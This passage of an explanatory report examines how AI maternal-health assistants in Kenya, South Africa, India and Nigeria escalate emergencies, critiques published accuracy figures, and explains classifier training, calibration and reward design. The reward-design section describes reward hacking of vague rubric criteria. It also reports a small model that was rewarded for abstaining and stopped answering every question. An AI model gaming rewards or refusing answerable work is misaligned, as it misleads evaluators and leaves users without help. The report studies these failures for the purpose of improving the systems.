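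Neither share measures how well PROMPTS escalates. The questions sent to nurses include complicated ones that aren't urgent, and some of the questions the software answers could be emergencies. Patel told Hamilton that the software classifies a question's type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy, but that figure combines two tasks and doesn't separate missed emergencies from false alarms.

The published response times also come from Jacaranda. The one-minute reply to high-priority messages appears in the trial paper, which cites Jacaranda's brochure and an earlier technical paper. According to a Penn State article about TRIM-AI, a sorting tool that PROMPTS adopted in June 2022, women who send flagged messages get a phone call within an hour. Both could be true, since a text is quicker than a call. But both figures may leave out women whose messages the software never flags.

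### What the PROMPTS trial found

The strongest evidence on PROMPTS comes from a randomised trial in 40 health facilities across eight Kenyan counties, which ran from November 2021 to August 2022. Interviewers invited pregnant women to join PROMPTS at half the facilities. Women at the other half weren't invited but could still sign up on their own. The researchers recruited 6,139 women and surveyed them by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. In the first survey, 85% of women from the PROMPTS facilities said they had received messages with pregnancy advice, compared with 9% of women from the other facilities.

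The researchers combined the women's answers into six scores. The five scores for knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care, and the content of check-ups after birth improved by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. These effects are small. An improvement of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The sixth score, which measured whether women sought care for danger signs, rose by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.08). A large average effect on care for danger signs is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

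| What women reported | Control facilities | PROMPTS facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about danger signs in pregnancy | 67% | 71% |
| Correct answers about danger signs in newborns | 64% | 65% |
| Reached the facility less than two hours before giving birth | 25% | 22% |
| Had at least two check-ups after the birth | 41% | 48% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% |
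| Sought care for their own danger sign after the birth | 14% | 16% |
| Sought care for a newborn's danger sign | 22% | 23% |

Some of the gains depend on the researchers' adjustment for differences such as age, schooling and county. Without it, only knowledge and newborn care clearly improved. *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation involved in the trial, describes "broad success" and better care-seeking but leaves out the weak result for danger signs.

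The danger-sign rows are also easy to misread as referral completion rates. The 54% in the control group is 908 of all 1,690 women surveyed during pregnancy, including those who had no danger sign. A healthy woman and a woman who bled and stayed at home both count as not seeking care.

The help desk could also be useful and barely change the average over all women. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 women write about an emergency, and the nurses persuade ten who would otherwise have stayed at home to seek care. That would be a very good result, but it would raise the share seeking care by only one percentage point, which is less than the trial's margin of error of about three points for danger signs in pregnancy. The trial also tested PROMPTS as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the help desk from that of the reminders and weekly advice.

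Knowledge of newborn danger signs didn't improve, possibly because the advice was hard to absorb. One text lists six signs, including a baby who doesn't pass urine every eight hours. The researchers suggest another reason, that mothers paid less attention to the messages once they had a baby to look after.

The survey missed or underrepresented several groups. The women were already attending antenatal clinics, lived an average of 24 minutes from a facility, and mostly had access to a motor vehicle. A woman three hours from care faces a much harder decision. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died. Kenya's maternal death rate is well over five times the United Nations goal of 70 per 100,000 births. At five times that goal, about 21 of the 6,139 women would die, or roughly ten in each group. Even if PROMPTS halved the risk, a difference of five deaths could easily be chance.

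The software has changed too. The trial's surveys during pregnancy ended in May 2022, before PROMPTS adopted TRIM-AI, and the service now uses a large language model. MIT Solve describes one based on Google's Gemma that answers common questions and passes riskier ones to nurses. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well this newer model recognises an emergency.

### Do 90% of flagged women reach hospital?

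AI4D says that 90% of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags receive timely hospital care, but it gives no source, number of cases or definition of "timely". If the figure is right, it would be an excellent result, given that the median completion rate for community health workers' malaria referrals was 67%.

The claim probably comes from Jacaranda itself. Penn State's article cites Jacaranda's own reporting for a similar, earlier figure, that 85% of the mothers in identified cases went to hospital. The article doesn't give the number of cases either. Neither figure can come from the trial, which didn't follow flagged cases.

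Jacaranda collects some of the information needed for such a count. Hamilton describes two women whom PROMPTS advised to go to hospital, one with a headache, fever and bleeding and one whose baby had stopped moving. Nurses later phoned both to make sure they had received treatment. Patel told Citizen Digital that staff call two days after a woman's treatment to ask how she is doing. If the 90% comes from calls like these, it depends heavily on whom the nurses call, because calls made only after treatment would miss women who never went.

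Suppose PROMPTS flags 1,000 women, nurses later reach 600 of them by phone, and 540 say they went to hospital. Jacaranda could accurately report that 90% of the women it reached had gone, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 400 went. The women nurses can't reach may have no battery, no signal or no control over the phone, and these problems also make it harder to get to hospital.

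The figure also leaves out emergencies that the software didn't flag. If the software flagged 80% of emergencies and 90% of those women reached care, only 72 of every 100 women with an emergency would be both flagged and treated. Even this number would overstate what the service achieved, because some of the 72 would have sought care without any advice.

Other figures for PROMPTS also look better outside the trial. Hamilton reports that enrolled women are 20% more likely to complete at least four antenatal visits. In the trial, the share who did so rose from 78% to 82%, a relative increase of about 5%. Mulago Foundation, a funder, reports in *Jacaranda Health* that Jacaranda's annual internal study shows larger changes in behaviour than its last randomised trial did. The service may have improved since 2022, but women who choose to enrol and keep reading the messages also probably differ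 from those who don't, a difference that randomisation removes.

### MomConnect: what 85% accuracy can hide

MomConnect, which South Africa's health department launched in 2014, has reached more than 5 million women. After it moved from SMS to WhatsApp, a small help desk was receiving over 1,000 questions a day. The non-profit Reach Digital Health therefore worked with the research organisation IDinsight on Ask-A-Question, which matches each question to a prepared answer and sends urgent ones to the help desk. (IDinsight's *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* describes the urgency classifier.)

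Ask-A-Question had handled over 600,000 questions by May 2025, with 85% accuracy in detecting urgency, according to *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026). Accuracy is the share of all messages that the system labels correctly, urgent and routine together. When few messages are urgent, it depends almost entirely on the routine ones. Here are four imaginary assistants that each receive 10,000 messages, of which 200 are urgent:

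| Assistant | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every emergency | 200 | 0 | 1,500 | 85% |
| Catches half | 100 | 100 | 1,400 | 85% |
| Catches none | 0 | 200 | 1,300 | 85% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98% |

The first three are equally accurate, although one catches every emergency and another catches none. The last is useless even though it has the highest accuracy.

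This problem seems real at MomConnect, though urgent messages may be more common there than in the example. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that about 100,000 urgent queries had needed a person by May 2025. It puts the total number of questions handled by 2025 at over 880,000, which is higher than the other source's total. Depending on which total is right, 11% to 17% of questions were urgent. A system that labelled every message routine would therefore be 83% to 89% accurate, a range that includes Ask-A-Question's 85%.

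Ask-A-Question may still catch most emergencies. The 100,000 may be the messages that the software flagged, which could include many false alarms. The 85% may also come from a test set with a higher share of urgent messages. If half of the test messages were urgent, 85% accuracy would mean a recall of at least 70%, because at most 15 of every 50 urgent messages could have been missed. Neither source specifies which messages the test used. Recall and precision would show how well the software detects emergencies, and anyone who calculated the accuracy from labelled messages can calculate both from the same data.

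MomConnect also compares its users with the rest of the country. Among mothers engaged with the service, 96% attended antenatal care, compared with 76% nationally, and 91% of their babies had the recommended vaccines, compared with 86%. But women sign up through public health facilities, so many were already attending a clinic when they joined, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the service from differences in who uses it. Reach Digital Health has also published a randomised trial of different ways of sending MomConnect messages. The trial measured health knowledge, antenatal visits and vaccination, which don't show how the help desk handles emergencies.

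### Asking MomConnect's users what they would do

Another study, registered as NCT06790069, looked more closely at urgency. In 2023, MomConnect users could try a symptom checker made by the German company Ada Health, which asks about symptoms and recommends how soon to seek care. *Can Mobile Health Tools Increase Safe Health-Seeking Behaviour?* reports that women in the study first said what they planned to do about their symptoms, then used the checker, and a week later reported what they had done. A panel of physicians reviewed randomly selected cases and compared the checker's advice with their own ratings of what was most appropriate and what was safe.

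Ada Health (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature Health* in June 2026 and reported that the checker had improved safe and appropriate care-seeking. The random selection of cases is a strength because it can reveal missed emergencies as well as false alarms.

The change in women's behaviour is weaker evidence because the study had no comparison group. A woman with a fever may plan to visit a clinic the next day, use the checker, feel better overnight and stay at home. She would have changed her plan without the checker too. Others may have gone to a clinic because their symptoms got worse, or because someone had just asked them to think about it.

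The two physician ratings, for safety and appropriateness, also have to be read together. If "safe" means that the advice was urgent enough, a checker that sent everybody to hospital would be perfectly safe but often inappropriate. The study's registration, *Evaluating the Impact of a Symptom Checker on Healthcare-seeking Decisions*, lists Ada Health as lead sponsor. Ada submitted it in January 2025, more than a year after data collection ended, so it can't show that the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data.

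The study also excluded women who couldn't complete an assessment in English on WhatsApp, and the registration gives illiteracy as one possible reason. Its results therefore apply to women who could read and answer a series of questions, and may not apply to a woman who sends only "pain in my belly."

### MATRI: more messages, but no health outcomes yet

The Indian assistant MATRI went live in January 2026 on an existing WhatsApp service. From 27 February, the platform randomly assigned new users to either MATRI or the older system, which recognises what a question is about and returns a prepared answer. Jha and colleagues followed 14,961 users with MATRI and 15,038 with the older system for 14 days each.

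They counted only substantive messages, so greetings, thanks and button presses didn't qualify:

| In the first 14 days | MATRI | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Users who sent at least one substantive message | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Substantive messages in total | 17,011 | 10,899 |
| Messages per assigned user | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Messages per active user | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Users who sent more than five messages | 6.4% | 3.6% |
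| Messages about a specific symptom, per assigned user | 0.38 | 0.24 |

MATRI's users sent 1.57 times as many messages per person as the other group. Because the platform assigned people at random and the groups were large, the assistant almost certainly caused the difference. But it hardly affected whether people wrote at all. Nearly four out of five users in each group sent nothing substantive in two weeks.

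Jha and colleagues are careful to call these results behavioural rather than clinical. The distinction matters because a user can send more messages without getting better care. Suppose one woman writes that she is bleeding, reads "go to hospital now" and leaves after sending one message. Another gets a vague answer, asks what it means, mentions her headache, asks again and stays at home after sending six. The pilot's main measure would rate the second conversation as more successful because it contains more messages from the user.

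Women sent MATRI about 5,600 messages about symptoms or conditions, compared with 3,600 to the older system. Some of the extra messages could have described danger signs that nobody would otherwise have heard about, but each one was also another chance to give false reassurance. The pilot results don't include how many were urgent, what MATRI told those women or whether they reached care. The 88.5% recall comes from a test before launch that used a different language model.

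The pilot's message count may also miss some low-literacy users. Its filter removes bare replies such as "yes" and "no", numbers on their own and responses that look like button presses. This is sensible for measuring curiosity about health, but it also excludes a woman's "no" to "Is there bleeding?" or her pressing 1 for "heavy", which can be the most useful information in the conversation.

The team monitors weekly for safety failures and has approval for a separate prospective trial. The randomised pilot could also supply some of the missing outcomes. Phoning a random tenth of its users would give a sample of about 3,000 people, close to the number in the PROMPTS survey conducted during pregnancy. Interviewers could ask whether anyone had a danger sign and where they went.

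### A voice hotline for health workers in Nigeria

Text is a barrier in all of these services. A Nigerian trial is testing a toll-free phone line instead, although its users are health workers rather than patients. A community health extension worker uses a basic phone, with no internet connection, to describe a case aloud and hear advice from a language model. PATH, a global health non-profit, describes the plan in *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025). PATH and the company Viamo enrolled 100 workers in Kano and Oyo states. Patient recruitment began on 26 June 2025 and was to continue until the hotline had logged about 3,000 patient encounters.

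The trial has an unusually strong safety check. Medical experts were to review the transcripts within the hour. If they judged an answer unsafe, one of them would phone the health worker with the right information and the team would try to reach the patient. Because the experts also review answers that raised no alarm at the time, they can find missed emergencies, but not danger signs that the worker never mentioned, since they have only the transcript.

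At launch, PATH said the main things to check were safety, accuracy, agreement with national guidelines and the workers' satisfaction. These would show whether the advice was good, but not whether patients did better than they would have with the same worker and no hotline. The experts' corrections also make the trial safer than an ordinary service would be, so they would partly explain a low rate of harm among patients. Anyone planning to run the hotline without experts would learn more from the number of answers the experts had to correct.

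### Flagging urgent messages for Kenyan nurses

Response time is easier to measure than treatment, and one Kenyan trial made it a main outcome. *Leveraging Interactive Text Messaging to Monitor and Support Maternal Health in Kenya* (University of Washington, 2022) describes the trial, AI-NEO (NCT05369806), in which software highlighted urgent messages for nurses. The trial followed 80 women at two hospitals in Kisumu County from late pregnancy until six weeks after the birth. The researchers measured how acceptable the service was and how many minutes nurses took to reply to urgent messages.

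The trial ended in October 2022, and its results have been on the trial registry since December 2023. Its design makes any change in response time hard to interpret. All 80 women had the flagging software, and the plan was to compare their nurses' response times with those in an earlier trial, Mobile WACh NEO. *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes* describes that earlier trial, which covered six Kenyan facilities and randomly assigned women to text messages or standard care. A nurse could reply faster in AI-NEO because of the flags, or because she had fewer women to look after.

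Average waiting times can also mislead if the software decides which messages count as urgent. Suppose it labels a woman's convulsions as routine and she waits all night for a reply. Her wait would go into the average for routine messages, and the average for urgent ones would look better than it should. A fair comparison needs people to decide which messages were urgent, without knowing how the software labelled them. Mislabelling may well matter here, because the best urgency models developed from Mobile WACh NEO messages fell short of the level their developers set for clinical usefulness.

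When a woman is haemorrhaging, the important interval runs from her first message to her treatment, and even an accurate measure of how quickly a nurse replies covers only part of it.

### Who and what is still missing from the figures

The PROMPTS trial shows how easily an evaluation can miss low-literacy users. About 95% of its participants could read English or Swahili without difficulty, and PROMPTS offered no audio at the time. The trial reports no separate results for the remaining 293 women. Even separate results could have distinguished only a difference of more than about 11 percentage points from chance, because 156 of these women were in the control group and 137 in the PROMPTS group.

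The trial of an earlier version of the service had the same limitation by design. Jones, Kimenju and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, chose Kiambu County partly because mothers there were likely to be literate and own a phone. AI-NEO let a woman who couldn't read join if someone at home helped her, but its 80 participants are far too few to compare results by literacy. According to The Agency Fund, Jacaranda plans to add speech to PROMPTS over ordinary phone lines. Women who can't read could then use it, which would make a proper comparison possible.

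Missed emergencies are harder to count, because someone first has to decide which messages were emergencies. *KinyaMed* (2026), which presents a collection of medical text in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, reports finding no validated method in any language for judging urgency from a patient's written words without an examination or follow-up questions. Telephone triage has established protocols, but a nurse on the phone can ask what the patient left out. Services can still have clinicians judge a sample of messages, and follow up the patients to see who was seriously ill.

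Published accounts of the services cover these outcomes:

| Service or study | Missed emergencies | Response time | Arrival at care | Health outcomes | Effects by literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | No; overall accuracy only | Jacaranda's own figures | Claims of 85–90% for flagged cases, with no case count; care-seeking reported by women in the trial | No; trial too small | No |
| MomConnect, Ask-A-Question | No; overall accuracy only | No | No | No | No |
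| MomConnect, symptom checker | Physicians reviewed a random sample | No | Women's own reports after a week | Only as problems "potentially" prevented | No; excluded women who couldn't complete it in English |
| MATRI | In a test before launch, not in live use | No | No | No | No |
| Nigerian voice hotline | Experts' review of transcripts, planned at launch | Not in the launch plan | Not in the launch plan | Not in the launch plan | Not in the launch plan |
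| AI-NEO | Not a registered outcome | Yes, compared with a separate trial | Not a registered outcome | Not a registered outcome | Not a registered outcome |

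## Training a system to escalate

PROMPTS and MomConnect have both used a classifier to find urgent messages. A classifier is a model that assigns each message one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on labelled examples until its labels mostly match those in the examples. Newer services tend to give a general language model written rules instead, but classifiers show most clearly where an urgency score comes from and how it can mislead.

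### TRIM-AI in Kenya

TRIM-AI, the sorting tool that PROMPTS adopted in 2022, started from XLM-RoBERTa, a model that had learned about 100 languages by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. It could read English or Swahili, but it did less well on messages that mixed them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe two further stages of training in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*. The model first trained on 939,819 unlabelled messages to PROMPTS, which taught it the users' spelling, slang and mixture of languages. For the second stage, the team used 107,714 messages that help-desk agents had sorted into 58 "intents", such as bleeding or back pain. The model learned from four-fifths of these, and the team kept the rest for testing.

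For each new message, TRIM-AI estimates the probability of every intent. It then averages the risk scores that experts have given the intents, weighted by these probabilities, to decide the message's place in the queue. Averaging can hide a serious but unlikely danger. Suppose convulsions score 10, fever 4 and a question about sleep 1. A message with a 20% chance of being about convulsions and an 80% chance of being about sleep scores 2.8, so it waits behind messages that are clearly about fever.

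Zhang and colleagues report a weighted F1 score of 0.774. F1 combines precision and recall:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it treats them as equally important. A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.64, and so does one with 50% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses half of the emergencies and the second misses a tenth. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each intent, giving common intents more weight. An intent that makes up 1% of messages contributes at most 0.01 to the total, so TRIM-AI could miss every one of those messages and its score would barely fall. Weighted F1 also counts confusing two harmless complaints as an error, so it measures how well TRIM-AI recognises topics and is a poor measure of how often it misses emergencies.

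The training on unlabelled messages raised the score only from 0.762 to 0.774. It raised a smaller version's score more, from 0.746 to 0.770, which is useful for a service with little computing power. Jacaranda's previous system, which translated every message into English first, scored 0.671.

TRIM-AI also helped decide which messages a person had to answer. If TRIM-AI was at least 75% confident of a message's intent, the service sent a fixed, clinically vetted reply. Below that, an agent took over, according to AAMC Center for Health Justice's *From Data to Research* (2023). Because this rule depends on how clear the topic is rather than how dangerous the problem is, a message plainly about bleeding gets an automatic reply, while a garbled question about vitamins goes to a person. The service partly made up for this by asking each woman whether the reply had answered her question. If she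 wrote "No" or didn't respond, the help desk had to contact her.

Other classifiers from this period were not accurate enough to work alone. Ngao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya*, used 11,129 messages that nurses had labelled, 21% of them urgent. They counted a model as useful for reducing nurses' reading if it ruled out at least 30% of messages while catching 95% of the urgent ones. They counted it as useful for choosing what nurses read first if it flagged at least 10% of messages and 95% of those were urgent. Their best model caught 45% of urgent messages, about half the messages it flagged were urgent, and it met neither standard at any cut-off. Adding the nurse's previous message to the input helped, because a reply like "yeah" is urgent if the nurse has just asked whether the headache is still there.

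### A small model for MomConnect

Privacy concerns make it hard to collect real messages for training. IDinsight therefore used Google's Gemini to generate about 13,000 messages based on about 4,000 sent to MomConnect, each about a chosen health problem. It then used a stronger version of Gemini to remove those that didn't clearly match the chosen problem. The whole process cost about $50.

IDinsight used the invented messages to fine-tune Gemma-2, a small open model, which means that it continued the model's training on this one task. The model receives a message and a list of 18 urgency rules, such as "Bad headache that won't go away". It returns the rule that fits best, or "not urgent", with a probability and a reason. IDinsight's *Gemma-2-2b-it Urgency Detection Model Card* gives the results on 3,000 other messages, most of them not urgent:

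| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.92 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen urgent message a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, but larger models with no special training did better than both. The fine-tuned model works only in English.

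The model gives its probability in steps of 0.05, so a service with a threshold of 2.9% would have to escalate every message that scored above zero. Many of the model's mistakes were on ambiguous messages, which help-desk staff normally settle by judgement. The training set contained few of these because Gemini had removed messages that didn't clearly match a rule. IDinsight proposes adding ambiguous messages and training the model to prefer one answer over another.

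### Written rules instead of trained labels

Noora Health runs a service in India that uses software to flag urgent messages for nurses. It had enough labelled messages to fine-tune a model but chose not to. Jagga and colleagues explain that fine-tuning would have put the clinical policy into the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, where clinicians can't read or edit it. The model would also have needed retraining every time a rule changed.

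Noora's first system gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of danger signs and asked it whether a message was an emergency. In the current system, Gemini only extracts the symptoms and the patient's circumstances, using a vocabulary that links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. An ordinary program then applies clinician-written rules, which originally numbered 231. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the last six months of pregnancy but not in the first three.

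| On 427 test messages, 147 of them emergencies | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 65.4% |
| Model with the clinicians' rules in its instructions | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| Model extracts symptoms, program applies the rules | 81.0% | 62.0% |

Writing the rules down produced nearly all of the improvement, wherever the service put them. Moving them into a separate program made no clear difference to accuracy, but clinicians have since added 48 rules without anyone having to retest the model. The system still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies. In live use, nurses marked 17.8% of its alarms as unnecessary, compared with 38% in the test. The live rate may be lower because the messages are easier, or because busy nurses don't mark every doubtful alarm as unnecessary.

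*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) found similar results using the guidelines that telephone nurses follow. A model that worked through them question by question was 95% accurate, while a model asked directly was 47% accurate and sent far too many people for urgent care. But the guided model read brief intake notes, which are tidier than most patients' messages.

A trained classifier is still cheaper and faster than a system like Noora's. TRIM-AI took about 28 milliseconds per message on a single graphics chip, while Noora's system takes about 2.5 seconds, not counting translation. A service can also use a classifier as a second check on its rules.

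### Giving rare emergencies more weight

When emergencies are rare, a classifier can be highly accurate without catching any, so ordinary training gives it little reason to learn what they look like. Developers can correct this by making errors on urgent messages count for more. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is larger the further the model's score is from the right answer. For a single message, the weighted loss is

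**L = −w·y·log(q) − (1 − y)·log(1 − q)**

where q is the model's score, y is 1 if the message is urgent and 0 if it isn't, and w is the extra weight on urgent messages. If the true chance of an emergency is p, the score that minimises the average loss is

**q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)**

When w is 50, a message with a 2% chance of being urgent gets a score of about 50%. The usual cut-off of 50% then corresponds to a true risk of 2%, which is the threshold for urgent advice if a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless trip. Choosing w is therefore the same value judgement as choosing the threshold, and it depends on local conditions. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, sets the penalty for a missed emergency at 50 where hospitals have room for more patients. It penalises needless referrals heavily where hospitals are nearly full.

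A team can easily apply this judgement twice. If it trains with a weight of 50 and also lowers the cut-off to 2%, the assistant will escalate nearly everyone, because it will hand over any case with a true risk of 0.04% (4 in 10,000) or more.

Giving urgent messages more weight in training also doesn't add variety. If a service has only 200 urgent messages, counting each one 50 times still gives the model only 200 examples of how people describe an emergency. Asking mothers and health workers for other ways to say "she is fitting" would help more.

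### Making 5% mean 5%

A score is calibrated if it matches what happens, so that 5 of every 100 messages with a score of 5% turn out to be urgent. Weighted training deliberately breaks this, but the formula above can be reversed to recover p. Other errors show up only when someone compares the scores with labelled messages that the model hasn't seen. Here is an invented check on 10,000 messages:

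| Average score | Messages | Truly urgent | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 60% | 200 | 75 | 37.5% |

If messages scored as 5% likely to be urgent are actually urgent 10% of the time, the simplest correction is to replace each score with the actual rate among messages with similar scores. With less data, fitting a smooth curve from scores to actual rates works better, because rates from small groups are unreliable. Among 100 messages scored at 5%, anywhere from one to nine would usually be urgent even if the scores were accurate. The service should then check the corrected scores on new messages, separately for each language and script, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

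The messages used for calibration also need the same share of emergencies as the real ones. If half of the calibration messages are urgent but only 2% of real messages are, a real message that scores 50% has a 2% chance of being urgent.

Researchers often summarise calibration as the average gap between score and actual rate, weighted by the number of messages. The average gap in the table is only 1.3 percentage points, because most messages are routine and their scores are nearly right. It therefore does not show the error in the 5% group, the group nearest the threshold. *TRIAGE* (2026), which trained a model to predict risk from medical records, reduced the average gap from 24.6 points to less than 9, but an error of several points would still make a threshold of 2.9% meaningless.

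General language models have the same weakness. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the probability that patients in written cases needed emergency care. The models ranked the cases well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for the four in the main comparison, but most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest having local clinicians review a modest sample of cases, then choosing the cut-off that causes the least harm on those cases. This works even if the share of patients who need emergency care among those scored at 20% isn't actually 20%, as long as the ranking is good and the relation between scores and outcomes stays stable.

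### Learning when a person should decide

A threshold on the risk assumes that a nurse is equally helpful with every message. Learning to defer drops that assumption. It trains the model and the rule for handing over at the same time, using records of how well nurses decide. One form of the loss is

**L = (1 − s)·M + s·(N + c)**

where s is the model's tendency to hand the message over, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), M is the harm from the model's own decision, N is the harm from the nurse's decision on the same message, and c is the nurse's time. Training lowers the average of L, so s rises for the kinds of message where N + c is smaller than M.

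Take two complaints, each with a 4% chance of being an emergency: a headache late in pregnancy, and a baby who is breathing fast. A nurse can ask about the headache by phone, so suppose she misses only a tenth of those emergencies. She can't see the baby's chest, so she misses a quarter. In both cases she needlessly sends 5% of the others to a clinic. With the earlier penalties (100 for a missed emergency, 2 for a needless trip and 1 for the nurse's time), 1,000 messages of each kind give:

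| | Headache | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends everyone for care | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Nurse decides: her time | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nurse decides: missed emergencies | 400 | 1,000 |
| Nurse decides: needless trips | 96 | 96 |
| Nurse decides: total | 1,496 | 2,096 |

The best policy is to pass the headaches to a nurse and send the babies straight to a clinic. A risk threshold can't separate the two, because the risk is 4% in both cases. Training the two parts together also lets the model specialize in the messages it keeps, because the loss multiplies M by 1 − s, so its mistakes on messages it hands over hardly count.

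For each training message, the method needs both the nurse's decision and the right decision. Services often record only the nurse's decision. If they treat that as the right answer, N is always zero and the nurse appears never to make a mistake. A service with nurses on duty only until eight would also have three problems that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists as outside its theory: missing labels, changes in experts' behaviour and limits on their availability.

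### Instructions and examples for a chatbot

A chatbot has to judge the risk and write the reply. The easiest way to improve both is to change its instructions. Changing them was part of the fix that made the Kenyan diabetes and pregnancy assistant stick to its urgent advice.

Instructions can also state how bad a missed emergency is. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it sent for immediate care rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Among other models, GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and small models that answered without reasoning first hardly changed. A service should therefore test how a stated ratio affects its model's referrals rather than assume the model follows it.

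Fine-tuning on dialogues is more work because clinicians must write the conversations, including the user's objections. The model learns to predict the clinician's replies word by word, so it copies whatever the examples contain. If every patient in them agrees to go after one reminder, the model gets no practice in answering a third objection. Examples can also teach a manner of speaking without the judgement behind it. Jacaranda uses mothers' questions to train its model in tone, empathy and greetings, its technology director told Citizen Digital, but these do not help the model recognise an emergency.

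An experiment with medical exam questions shows how a model can learn a phrase without learning when to use it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then trained it further with rewards. It said "I don't know" to 21% of the test questions, three times as often as a version that had only the reward training. But both versions got about half of the questions they did answer right, so the first wasn't singling out the questions it would have got wrong. A chatbot trained on dialogues that mention a nurse at random might likewise offer a nurse more often without learning which users need one.

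### Rewarding the right reply

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like the best ones. The score can come from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For a pregnant woman who reports bleeding, clinicians might give 10 points for telling her to go to hospital now and 4 for asking how she will travel, and subtract 10 for suggesting that the bleeding is normal. A reply that sends her to hospital but adds that light bleeding is usually normal would then get 0. Another language model scores the replies, so training can use thousands of conversations.

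Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, trained a small version of the open model Qwen3 in this way. They tested it on the hardest part of HealthBench, where physicians wrote the marking criteria. Its score on conversations about emergency referral rose from 9.3 to 39.9 out of 100 after training on about 2,000 dialogues, and to 51.6 after 28,000. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 20.5. These scores are percentages of the available points and don't measure how many emergencies the model caught. A language model wrote the criteria used in training by imitating other HealthBench criteria, so some of the gain may come from learning what this test rewards, although Wang and colleagues argue against this. The score for quality of communication fell from 57.5 to 42.1, which could cancel out much of the benefit for users who read little.

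A model may also learn to score well without writing better replies, which is called reward hacking. If a criterion says only "mentions seeking care", a model can meet it by ending every message with "consult a doctor if worried", even when the user asked a routine question about vitamins. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics edited by doctors made triage and escalation more consistent than automatically drafted ones did, and reduced the hacking of vague criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rechecks trained models with three judges and counts a criterion only if all three agree. Rubrics for emergencies should also penalise unnecessary escalation, because otherwise the easiest way to score well is to send everyone to hospital.

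### Rewarding "I don't know"

Rewards can also teach a model when to leave a question to someone else. Suppose it gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, its average reward for answering is 2p − 1. *TIAR* (2026) points out that it should therefore answer only when p is above 50%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.3 raises that threshold to 65%.

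Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tried several such rewards on medical exam questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B before training | 67.5% | 32.5% | not offered |
| Qwen-3-4B, reward of 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reward of 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, reward of −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, reward of 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

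With a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave a third as many wrong answers as before, and 82% of its answers were right. It also stopped answering many questions it used to get right. Granite, a smaller model, stopped answering altogether. In a health service, the same failure would put every message in the nurses' queue. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but Granite's failure is clear.

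Rewards that penalize all errors equally don't suit emergencies, where one kind of error is much worse. A service could base the rewards on the earlier penalties for a missed emergency, a needless trip and a nurse's time. A model that learned perfectly from these rewards would follow the thresholds that the penalties imply. Because emergencies are rare, the training set would need a much higher share of them than real traffic contains, and the team would have to correct for that difference afterwards.

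Two other methods deal with what happens after the model declines to answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives the model a special symbol that stops the reply and triggers a fallback. Software can detect a symbol reliably, whereas a sentence about contacting a nurse may not alert anyone. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse to guess and then ask for the missing information. That order suits a vague question about a medicine, but if a woman is bleeding, the assistant has to give urgent advice before asking anything.

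### Why users' ratings are a poor guide

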